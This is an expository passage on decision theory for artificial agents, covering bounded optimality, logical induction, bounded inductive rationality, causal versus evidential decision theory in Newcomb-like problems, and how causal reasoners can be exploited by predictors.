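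Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, but they regard its unlimited computation as a serious limitation. Reflective AIXI is embedded in its environment, but it is still an ideal agent. An agent with unlimited computation will also miss considerations that matter a great deal for real machines. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that AIXI's ideal policy leaves out the effort saved by doing a piece of work once and reusing the result. AIXI has no reason to write anything down to save effort, whereas a limited agent might get much of its ability from doing so.

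### Bounded optimality

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people should judge a decision relative to the information, time and computing power the decision-maker had. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this idea to current software agents, which must choose how much computation, money and human attention to use for each decision. But this standard needs a precise definition before anyone can prove that a machine meets it.

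The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that agents maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. A chess program that met this standard would make the best possible use of its time on each move, and would stop thinking when further thought was no longer worthwhile. But working out the best use of the time also takes time, and is often a harder problem than choosing the move. The program would then have to decide how long to spend on that problem, and so on without end.

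Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, stop this regress by comparing whole programs. Let *M* be a machine, *L*ₘ the set of programs it can run, and *p*(*E*) the probability that it will face environment *E*. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}\ \sum_{E}p(E)\,V(l,M,E),$$

where *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of everything that happens when *M* runs *l* in *E*. Each program comes with some way of deciding when to stop thinking, however crude, and its score already reflects all the time it spends on this. The program doesn't have to justify its method while the clock is running.

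Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with eight megabytes of memory, playing chess against human grandmasters under tournament rules. The memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of these must have the best expected score, and the machine can run it, but Russell and Subramanian do not identify which one it is.

This standard avoids the trouble that Professor Procrastinate got into by imitating an ideal professor. It scores a program by what will actually happen, including any later mistakes, rather than by how closely it resembles a perfect reasoner. Russell and Subramanian suspected that programs designed to eventually find the ideal choice would be poor starting points for finding the best program a real machine can run, though they acknowledged that they hadn't proved it.

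They work out the best program for some simple machines. Suppose a machine has three rules for choosing an action. The rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run, and their choices are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A deadline will arrive between 0 and 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely, and acting on no rule is worth 0. The slowest rule has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle rule has a 50% chance, so running it alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest rule would be worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455 and the middle one 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The better program therefore depends on the machine, which we couldn't learn from a description of the ideal choice alone.

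A program can also run several rules in turn and act on the best one that finishes. Russell and Subramanian calculated how much this could help a mail-sorting machine that reads addresses and must clear each letter before the next one arrives. With letters arriving at an average of six a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

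### Finding the best program

Such calculations are possible because the machine is simple and the designer knows its rules and deadlines. If the designer has to learn the rules from experience, the loss is still limited. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned rule falls short of the best rule of its length by at most ε, and its estimated value is off by at most δ, the resulting program is within ε + 2δ of the best one. Nobody has comparable results for the space of all programs on an ordinary computer. Bounded optimality defines precisely which program is best, but in most cases searching for that program is impossible.

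The designer also has limited time and must at some point stop looking for a better program. In that sense the regress has moved from the machine to its designer. This is still an improvement, because the designer searches once and the machine may run the program millions of times.

Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard that a designer has more hope of meeting. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if a machine *k* times faster would make up for its faults in all sufficiently complex environments:

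$$\exists k,n_0\ \ \forall l',\ \forall n>n_0:\quad V^*(l,kM,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n)$$

*V\** is the program's worst result across all environments of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the machine sped up *k* times. *k* has to be the same for every rival program *l′*.

They use this standard to deal with unknown deadlines. A designer who has a good program for each *known* deadline can run the programs for 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on in order, keeping the best answer so far. For any deadline *t*, the first program in the series that uses at least *t* seconds uses less than 2*t*, and finishing it and all those before it takes less than 4*t*. A machine four times faster therefore always finishes that program by the deadline. The standard is weak because even a program that needs a machine a billion times faster can meet it. Someone who has to act on today's machine needs to know *k*, but the definition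 only requires that some *k* exists.

Another standard limits how often an agent may fail compared with an optimal one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent as one whose chance of reaching a goal is at least a fixed fraction of the optimal agent's chance, for goals up to a certain complexity. This standard applies to an agent now, not just in the long run, but it presupposes a definition of optimal behaviour. That causes no difficulty in the paper, because the agent there sees its whole environment and nobody is predicting what it will do.

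### Predictors and the designer's choice

Russell and Subramanian's environments respond only to what the agent does, so none of them contains a predictor who reads the agent's program. One can add such a predictor by letting *V* depend on the program itself. The best program for Newcomb's problem then takes one box. A designer who follows CDT would also choose that program if she installs it before the predictor reads it, for the same reason that a CDT agent would commit in advance to taking one box.

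The disagreement between CDT and EDT returns if the designers resemble each other. Suppose two designers with the same training and habits of thought each write a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the other's. If the programs can't read each other, a designer who follows CDT will write one that defects, and one who follows EDT may write one that cooperates. Comparing programs doesn't settle which designer is right. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, warn that the designer of a bounded-optimal agent may face the same paradoxes she was trying to spare the agent.

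Limits on computation can change which outcomes of a game are stable. If two players with unlimited computation know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only stable outcome is for both to defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with sufficiently limited memory also have a stable outcome in which they mostly cooperate.

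### Logical induction

A designer comparing programs has to estimate what they will do without running them all to completion. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the result of a computation. Its laws require that if one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every claim implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but a real reasoner who hasn't calculated it should be only about 10% confident that it is a 7.

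*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a standard, based on a stock market, for such a reasoner. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow process proves more theorems each day, and the reasoner revises its prices without waiting for a proof.

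Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for ever larger *n*. A trader can sell one share for each digit. It will have to pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, so it makes an average of 20 cents a share. It can limit how much it risks at any time by waiting for earlier bets to be settled before making new ones. Its profits will still grow forever unless the reasoner's price moves towards 10 cents.

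A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every outcome that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a logical inductor has to learn any pattern in mathematics that an efficient method can detect, because otherwise some trader could profit from it.

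The logical induction criterion is a looser version of the ban on Dutch books. A logical inductor can have inconsistent prices and lose money to many traders, as long as no efficient trader can win unlimited money from it. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard and that a large enough computer could run. It simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing.

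The standard places no constraint on today's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Its first billion days of prices could be replaced with nonsense, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. They acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

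Logical induction is also a theory of belief, and turning it into a theory of choice is difficult. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that it does let an agent facing an unfamiliar program put a price on "this program will cooperate" and revise that price before anyone finds a proof. But an agent also needs to know what would happen if it took an act that it never takes. It might try to use the price of a bet that applies only if it takes that act. If it never does, every such bet is void, so no trader can profit by correcting a mistaken price. The agent could keep avoiding a good option because of an estimate it never tests, as the EDT agent did in the cosmic-ray case.

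Occasional random choices would force some tests. But Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a standard of rationality should require an agent to act at random, and random choices didn't help in Troll Bridge.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar standard directly to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round *t* it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't involve the rewards that other options would have given.

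The agent also has a list of *hypotheses*, such as all the programs that run within a certain time. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- *It doesn't overestimate.* In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- *It covers every hypothesis.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations in some set of rounds *M*, and the hypothesis must keep falling short of its promises *h*ₜ. Its record up to round *T* is

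$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

and this must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

To see how the conditions work together, suppose each round offers a choice between a known sum *x* and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1, and 0 otherwise. A theory for perfect reasoners would require the agent to calculate the digit, but this agent can't predict the digits any better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises a reward of *x*. Another always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than ½. Following either hypothesis earns at least the promised reward on average, so the agent can't go on rejecting either. Its estimates must eventually be at least about ½ or *x*, whichever is larger. Since it can't overestimate, it has to earn that much, which requires choosing the bet when *x* is below ½ and the known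 sum when *x* is above it.

An auction produces an agent that meets both conditions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the winner, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(*n i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. Its total allowance grows without limit over time, so it can always afford another test eventually. But the sum paid to all hypotheses in each round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average loss from failed tests becomes negligible in the long run.

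### What the agent learns about predictors

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always pays at least some amount when the agent takes it, and an efficient hypothesis can identify that option and the amount, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. They conclude that the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. With a perfect predictor, taking one box pays $1,000,000 every time, so a hypothesis that predicts this payoff is always correct. The agent must therefore average $1,000,000 in the long run, and it can't do that by taking both boxes, which pays only $1,000. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time and the agent can't detect any pattern in the errors, a related theorem guarantees an average of $990,000.

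The agent reaches the same answer as EDT here without estimating what it would have got by choosing differently. This matters in what Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, where one option pays ½ and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect reasoner who knew what both options were worth would always pick the option she had predicted she wouldn't, which is a contradiction. The inductive agent learns to take the ½. Standard theories of learning would count this as a failure because they measure an agent's *regret*, the difference between what it got and what another option would have paid. The agent would have a regret of ½ in every round, but it could never have collected the extra ½ because the second option pays 0 whenever the agent picks it.

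The theory doesn't give the answers that supporters of UDT want, however. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see what each box holds, so a hypothesis that recommends taking both can forecast the exact payoff, and the forecast will always be correct. The agent therefore learns to take both boxes, and a good predictor leaves the large one empty. It would also learn to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail, because it chooses the best act in each round, given what it sees, rather than choosing a policy.

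Demski described a similar limit in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. He expected that an EDT agent that learns from experience would take one box only if the predictor knows the agent's choice better than the agent does. Otherwise the agent already knows enough about what it is about to do that its act gives no further evidence about the prediction, and it learns to take both boxes.

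When two inductive agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each is sure to average at least 1 in the earlier table of payoffs, because defecting always pays at least that. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives each player more than this minimum, there are agents that meet both conditions and whose play settles arbitrarily close to it. They can learn to cooperate almost every time, even though each cares only about the current round. This could happen if both test defection in the same rounds. Each then earns 1 from defecting and concludes that hypotheses that recommend it can't deliver more than the 2 that cooperation brings. But other agents that meet the conditions end up defecting almost every time, so a designer who wants cooperation has to find some other way to secure it.

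Anyone with a suitable list of hypotheses can build an inductive agent by running the auction, whereas bounded-optimal programs are usually very hard to find. The auction needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, outside trivial cases, an agent that covers all the hypotheses that run within a given time limit must exceed that limit. The tradeoff is that their standard guarantees nothing about any particular decision. They argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on whatever problem it is given, so they require only that the agent learns eventually.

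This is reasonable for a long series of small bets, where a failed test does little harm. It is much less reassuring for the kind of system that worried Soares and Fallenstein. If a hypothesis predicts a large reward for an act that would in fact destroy the agent or kill the people around it, the agent can discredit the hypothesis only by performing the act.

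## The case that causal reasoning is good enough for capable systems

An agent with a causal model can often estimate the result of an unfamiliar act beforehand, while an inductive agent has to try the act to find out. Estimating results in advance is most of what people want from a machine that plans. Engineers can perhaps build capable systems that reason causally without resolving the decision problems that involve predictors and copies.

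Soares and Fallenstein raise this view only as a supposition and don't name anyone who holds it. They do accept that causal reasoning may be powerful enough for very capable systems. In their research agenda, they warn that people might build such systems well before anyone knows how to make them reliable.

On this view, a system that ranks its acts by their causal effects can do very well at almost every problem it will meet, and loses too little in Newcomblike problems to matter. A more modest version treats CDT as a starting point from which the system might later find a better theory.

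People who think CDT is correct need different arguments from people who think it is wrong but sufficient. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, points out that someone deciding what to program into an AI system can fairly dismiss a problem that the system would never face. But a theory of ideal rationality has to give the right answer in every possible problem, so philosophers who think CDT is correct have to defend its answer to Newcomb's problem directly.

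### Lewis's reply on riches

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis answers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He says he never had a choice about the million, because the opaque box was already empty when he chose, and taking it alone would have left him with nothing.

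Lewis then asked whether one-boxers are bound to accept this reply. They would be if a predictor could treat them in the same way, so he imagined one who leaves the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally *by the standard of EDT*. Let *p*₁ be the agent's probability of finding the million if she takes one box, and *p*₂ her probability of finding it if she takes both. EDT favours one box when

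$$1{,}000{,}000\,p_1 > 1{,}000{,}000\,p_2 + 1{,}000, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_1 > p_2 + 0.001 .$$

There are three possibilities:

- If taking one box is irrational by EDT's standard, the predictor rewards people who do it. Then *p*₁ is close to 1 and *p*₂ is close to 0, which makes taking one box rational.
- If taking both boxes is irrational, he rewards that instead. Then *p*₂ is close to 1 and *p*₁ is close to 0, which makes taking both rational.
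- If the options are tied, neither is irrational and he never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so they aren't tied.

Each possibility leads to a contradiction, so this predictor can't exist. One-boxers can lose money unexpectedly, but they can't expect to lose it by being rational. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the argument was a standoff, since both sides can consistently keep their view of whether the money proves anything.

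Later causalists have tried to do better. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, writes a dialogue in which a two-boxer decides that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. By that measure, two-boxing does well in Newcomb's problem, since it adds $1,000 to whatever she would otherwise have had. But her argument relies on a new causal theory, so it isn't a plain defence of CDT.

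Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the standoff by comparing two experiments. In one, the experimenter varies the *act* and holds the prediction fixed, and people who take both boxes get $1,000 more. In the other, she varies the *decision theory* that people follow and lets the predictor respond to it. People whose theory recommends one box then tend to get $1,000,000, while those whose theory recommends two tend to get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks the dispute is about what to vary. He doesn't think the result vindicates EDT, because EDT agents end up as poor as CDT agents when both boxes are transparent.

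An engineer who chooses a machine's program is also choosing its decision theory, so Lewis's reply is little help to her, even if it is right about the person standing in front of the boxes. Some causalists would agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational. Someone can therefore believe that CDT is the correct theory of choice and still not want to install it in a machine.

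### What causal reasoning already does

The case that causal reasoning is good enough begins with its record in statistics, game theory and AI. Soares and Fallenstein point out that statisticians use CDT's reasoning, which they call "potential outcomes". To assess a drug, a statistician imagines two results for each patient, one with the drug and one without it, and estimates the average difference. She can't just compare patients who chose the drug with patients who didn't, because sicker patients may be more likely to choose it. In game theory, a player finds her best reply by holding the other players' strategies fixed. Many AI programs use decision networks, which are diagrams with nodes for choices, chance events and utility. The program sets the choice to each option in turn and calculates the expected utility.

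Nobody had to solve Newcomb's problem before using these methods. CDT also has theoretical support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information, roughly the principle that free evidence should never be worth avoiding. This property is useful in a system meant to do science.

### The tickle defence

EDT often gives the same advice as CDT, which leaves fewer problems in which the choice between them matters. Eells's defence of EDT, the *tickle defence*, explains why. Suppose that a cause *C* produces both a sign *S* and an effect *E*. Someone who already knows whether *C* is present learns nothing more about *E* from *S*:

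$$P(E \mid C\ \&\ S) = P(E \mid C)$$

Statisticians say that *C* "screens off" *S* from *E*. In the smoking lesion case, for example, imagine 1,000 people, half of whom feel a craving to smoke. The percentages below are invented and show what share of each group has the lesion.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| **Feel the craving** | 400 people, 90% | 100 people, 90% |
| **Don't feel it** | 100 people, 10% | 400 people, 10% |
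| **Everyone** | 500 people, 74% | 500 people, 26% |

A person who feels the craving has a 90% chance of having the lesion whether or not she smokes. An EDT agent who knows she feels the craving therefore smokes. Smoking would look like terrible news to someone who saw only the bottom row.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor bases his guess on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the guess. She considers the million equally likely whichever option she takes, so she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

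Philosophers have found several gaps in this argument. Paul Horwich objected that an agent might know her beliefs and desires but not how they produce her choice. If she doubted that she maximises expected utility, for instance, her choice would still be informative. Eells replied with a version in which the agent learns about her own choice as she deliberates. Howard Sobel argued that this version doesn't cover every case, and that even when EDT gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason. Simon Huttegger, who revived the approach in 2023, accepts that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does.

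Abram Demski made the same distinction when he described what an EDT agent would learn from experience. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he added that such an agent might take one box at first, because on a simple view of the world its acts are correlated with whatever resembles them. He also suggested that a CDT agent might learn to take one box from a perfect predictor. If it has to discover causes by experiment, it will find the million every time it takes one box and never when it takes both, so none of its experiments could show that the choice doesn't cause the million. Demski acknowledged that this depends on contentious assumptions about how a CDT agent learns.

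The tickle defence therefore only partly supports the claim that causal reasoning is good enough. It shows that a self-aware agent often gains nothing by switching from CDT to EDT, but not that either theory does well, since an agent that had reliably committed itself to taking one box could still end up with more money than an agent following either theory.

Scott Garrabrant thought that the defence works for Bayesian agents but that "all agents have weird non-Bayesian epistemics". If so, EDT and CDT may recommend different acts in the machines people can build, and he expected CDT's structure to work better there. One likely reason is that CDT doesn't require an agent to estimate how likely it is to perform each act, whereas EDT divides by that estimate. In the cosmic-ray case, a bad estimate of this kind kept the EDT agent from ever trying the better act.

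### How much a causal reasoner loses

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a way to measure the cost of CDT. Suppose an opponent matches the agent's move with probability *r*, whichever move the agent makes. With the payoffs used earlier, agents who cooperate and agents who defect earn on average

$$\text{cooperate: } 2r \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } r\times 1+(1-r)\times 3 = 3-2r .$$

Defectors earn less by 4*r* − 3, which is positive only when *r* is above 0.75.

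| Chance of a match | Cooperate | Defect | Loss from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Against a stranger who has a 50% chance of making the same choice, defecting earns one point more on average than cooperating. Even when the chance of a match is 90%, a CDT agent earns on average only a third less than it would by cooperating. A philosopher who thinks CDT is correct wouldn't call this a loss, because each cooperator would have earned one more point by defecting if the other player's choice had stayed the same. People who think CDT is wrong but good enough accept that it is a loss and argue that it is small.

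Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system that reasons causally makes 10,000 decisions, each worth 1.8 if it chooses well. Ten of them are dilemmas against an opponent that makes the same choice as the system 90% of the time. The system defects in those ten and chooses perfectly in the rest, so it gives up 0.6 in each dilemma, or 6 out of a possible 18,000 (about 0.03%). A rival follows a different theory and cooperates in the ten dilemmas, but the extra reasoning lowers its earnings from the other 9,990 decisions by 0.1%. It loses about 18, three times what the causal reasoner gave up.

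This result depends on the stakes as well as on how often such problems arise. If a fraction *f* of decisions are dilemmas of this kind, and their payoffs are *s* times larger than usual, the average loss per decision is

$$f \times s \times (4r-3).$$

If the ten dilemmas are worth a thousand times as much as other decisions, the causal reasoner gives up 6,000 of the roughly 36,000 it could have earned, or about a sixth. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, taking both boxes earns $979,000 less on average than taking one, so meeting the problem once in a thousand decisions costs as much as losing $979 on every decision.

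Nobody has measured *f* or *s* for the systems people expect to build. Barnett thinks an AI system is far more likely than a person to run alongside copies of itself, and to have source code that others can read and exploit. The calculation also assumes *f* is fixed, but *f* won't stay fixed if adversaries seek out cases where causal reasoners do badly.

### Causal models inside capable agents

Some recent theorems suggest that capable systems will have causal knowledge whether or not anyone designs them to. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision based on observations. Someone then changes the agent's surroundings and tells it what has changed, and it must choose well without further training. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To assess these patients, she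 needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

They prove that if an agent chooses optimally after every change of a certain broad class, one can almost always reconstruct from its choices the full causal diagram of everything that affects its payoff, along with the probabilities. The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Here is a simplified version of the method:

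1. A doctor earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a patient is ill, and she guesses "well". An observer wants to know what probability of illness, *p*, she is working with.
2. The observer offers a mixture. With probability *q* he leaves the patient alone, and otherwise he makes the patient ill. The chance of illness is now *qp* + (1 − *q*).
3. He lowers *q* until she switches to guessing "ill", which happens when this chance reaches one half. If she switches at *q* = 5/8, then *p* must be 20%.
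4. He repeats the procedure with patients who have all received a drug. If she now switches at *q* = 5/9, then *p* is 10%, so her choices reflect a belief that the drug halves the risk.

An agent that is only nearly optimal yields an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small. The model may omit the weakest causal links. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its surroundings, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change the disease. Richens and Everitt expect that others could remove this restriction.

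*General agents contain world models* does cover agents that change their surroundings. Its bounded agent, defined earlier, reaches every goal of up to *n* steps with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability. If *P* is the true chance that an act leads from one state to another, an observer can recover an estimate *P̂* from the agent's behaviour, with

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

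The observer does this by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For instance, he could ask it to make a sticky door open either at most 70 times in 100 tries or more than 70 times. The goal it picks shows which result it treats as more likely.

If an agent can handle long goals, its behaviour reveals a lot about the chances of events in its environment, even if the agent is fairly poor. Suppose an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent at goals of up to 101 steps. If an event has a 50% chance, the agent's behaviour determines that chance to within 10 percentage points, or to within 1 point if the goals run up to 10,001 steps. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next act need not have a model of these chances at all. A very capable agent could also be badly wrong about rare events. If the true chance is 0.1%, the 101-step agent's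 estimate could be off by about 0.6 points, six times the chance itself.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that can achieve fewer kinds of goal. These papers use "world model" narrowly, to mean an estimate of how likely each act is to lead to each result. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that other researchers use the term for other things, such as video generators and learned simulators.

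### Having a causal model and following CDT

None of these theorems shows that a capable agent follows CDT. A causal model describes how things affect one another, but an agent still needs a rule for using it to choose. In a perfect causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the agent's disposition to the prediction and to its act, and from the prediction and the act to the payoff. Agents with this same diagram can choose differently. An agent that cuts the arrow into its act, as CDT requires, takes both boxes. An agent takes one box if it leaves the arrow in place and treats the act as evidence, or if it intervenes on its disposition.

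The theorems also don't cover the problems in which these rules disagree. In Richens and Everitt's setting, the agent's decision depends only on what it has observed, so given those observations, its choice gives no further evidence about the world. In the 2025 paper, the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's act. EDT and CDT agents would therefore make the same choices in both settings.

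Richens and Everitt's converse result comes closer to showing that causal reasoning is good enough. They prove that a causal model is enough to find the best choice after any change of the kind they consider, for any payoff that depends on the variables in the model. If the model is slightly wrong, the loss is small and roughly proportional to the error. They suggest that this could explain how training for one narrow purpose produces broad competence, since an agent can reuse a model it learned for one task on others. So causal reasoning provably suffices for a large class of problems, but that class excludes problems involving predictors or copies of the agent.

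### What CDT leaves unspecified

Soares and Fallenstein reply to the supposition that CDT is good enough by asking what an engineer would actually be building. To apply CDT, she sets the agent's action in a causal diagram and computes the effects, but CDT includes no method for finding the action, or the other parts of the diagram, in a description of a real machine.

Philosophers have fixed some gaps of this kind. A simple version of CDT gives each state of the world a probability that doesn't vary with the act, then averages the payoffs. Lewis noticed that the answer depends on how one divides up the states. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The averages are then the same as EDT's, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so a formula meant to express CDT recommends one box. This happens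 because whether the prediction is right depends on what the agent does. Lewis avoided the problem by allowing only states that specify what does and doesn't depend causally on the act. Sobel and Joyce later found formulas that give the same answer however one divides the states.

Finding the action is harder. Pearl's method needs a single node for it, but an accurate description of a computer contains only transistors, and some of them may fail. The boundary is even less clear if the agent runs on several machines at once. An engineer can ignore the parts and draw one node labelled "action", but may leave out something that matters.

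Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. Suppose an elaborate plan is worth 10 and a simple one is worth 8, but the elaborate plan has a 30% chance of overheating the machine and yielding nothing, so its expected value is 7. If *carrying out* the plan produces the heat, the engineer can add a node for heat downstream of the action, and CDT gives the right answer. If *working out* the plan produces the heat, the heat comes before the action. CDT then assigns both plans the same chance *h* of overheating and prefers the elaborate one, because 10(1 − *h*) is greater than 8(1 − *h*). That is the right choice once the agent has finished thinking, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to start. For that, the engineer would have to treat the decision to think as a separate action with its own node. Soares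 and Fallenstein find it plausible that diagrams can capture such problems, but say it isn't yet obvious how.

They also ask how to identify the policies available to an agent and what counts as an observation. A camera image seems a clear case, but it is less obvious whether a stored memory or a half-finished calculation is something the agent observes or part of the agent.

These are reasonable questions, but they count more against CDT as a definition of good decisions than against its usefulness. Soares and Fallenstein concede that treating the action as a single node may be "a fine computational expedient for practical decision making". The designer of a chess program can call the move the action and never think about transistors. The questions don't favour CDT's rivals either. A diagram for UDT needs everything CDT's does and must also show which physical processes run the same algorithm,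 which Soares and Fallenstein consider significantly harder.

The gaps matter more if engineers plan to use CDT only until the system finds something better. Soares and Fallenstein think this plan would change what researchers need to study but wouldn't remove the need for more research on decision theory. The system would begin its search with its designers' definitions of its actions and observations, and it would judge any proposed replacement by the theory it already had.

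## Whether causal reasoners can be exploited, and whether they would repair themselves

The earlier estimate of how much an agent loses by using CDT assumed that Newcomblike problems occur at a fixed frequency. That is reasonable for problems nobody arranges. But if someone makes money each time a causal reasoner faces a certain problem, she has a reason to arrange it as often as she can, for the highest stakes she can get.

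Nobody has a financial incentive to offer Newcomb's problem to a CDT agent, because the predictor only gives money away and a CDT agent who expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a CDT agent hands money to an opponent even though it could have declined to play and lost nothing.

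### An offer that causal reasoners accept at a loss

In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both know her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

Suppose 100 buyers each take a box. The seller collects $100. In 75 cases she foresaw the purchase, so the box is empty. The other 25 boxes hold $3 each, which costs her $75. She keeps $25, or $0.25 a sale. An EDT agent declines to buy, because a box he buys is probably empty.

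A CDT agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities he gives, before choosing, to the seller having predicted that he would buy the first box or the second, and let *p*₀ be the probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box is full unless she expected him to buy it, so it is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂. The second is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Together these come to

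$$(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1)=1+p_0\ \ge\ 1,$$

so at least one box has a 50% chance or better of holding $3. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and he buys it.

The buyer and the seller both expect to profit, and both calculate correctly, but they use different probabilities. The buyer uses the probability that the box is full without taking his own choice into account, while the seller uses the probability that it is full given that he chose it. Once he has paid, he agrees with her that the box is probably empty, and he knows beforehand that he will.

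With $3 in the boxes, the seller profits on average if she is right more than two thirds of the time. A weaker predictor can still profit by offering a smaller prize. A CDT agent will buy when the prize is above $2, and a seller who is right with probability ½ + ε profits when it is below $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, a prize of $2.10 earns her an average of 5.5 cents a sale. An agent therefore has to be completely unpredictable to be safe, and few people are. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that looks for patterns in how people play and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

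### A certain loss

A defender of CDT might object that the buyer loses only on average, and that the two theories disagree about how to take averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer with a second version of the case. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows all this but can't commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday.

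On Monday, a CDT agent predicts Tuesday's purchase as he would any other future event. He expects to buy a box that is probably empty and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20 to avoid this. He has then lost $0.20 for certain, although he could have declined both offers and lost nothing.

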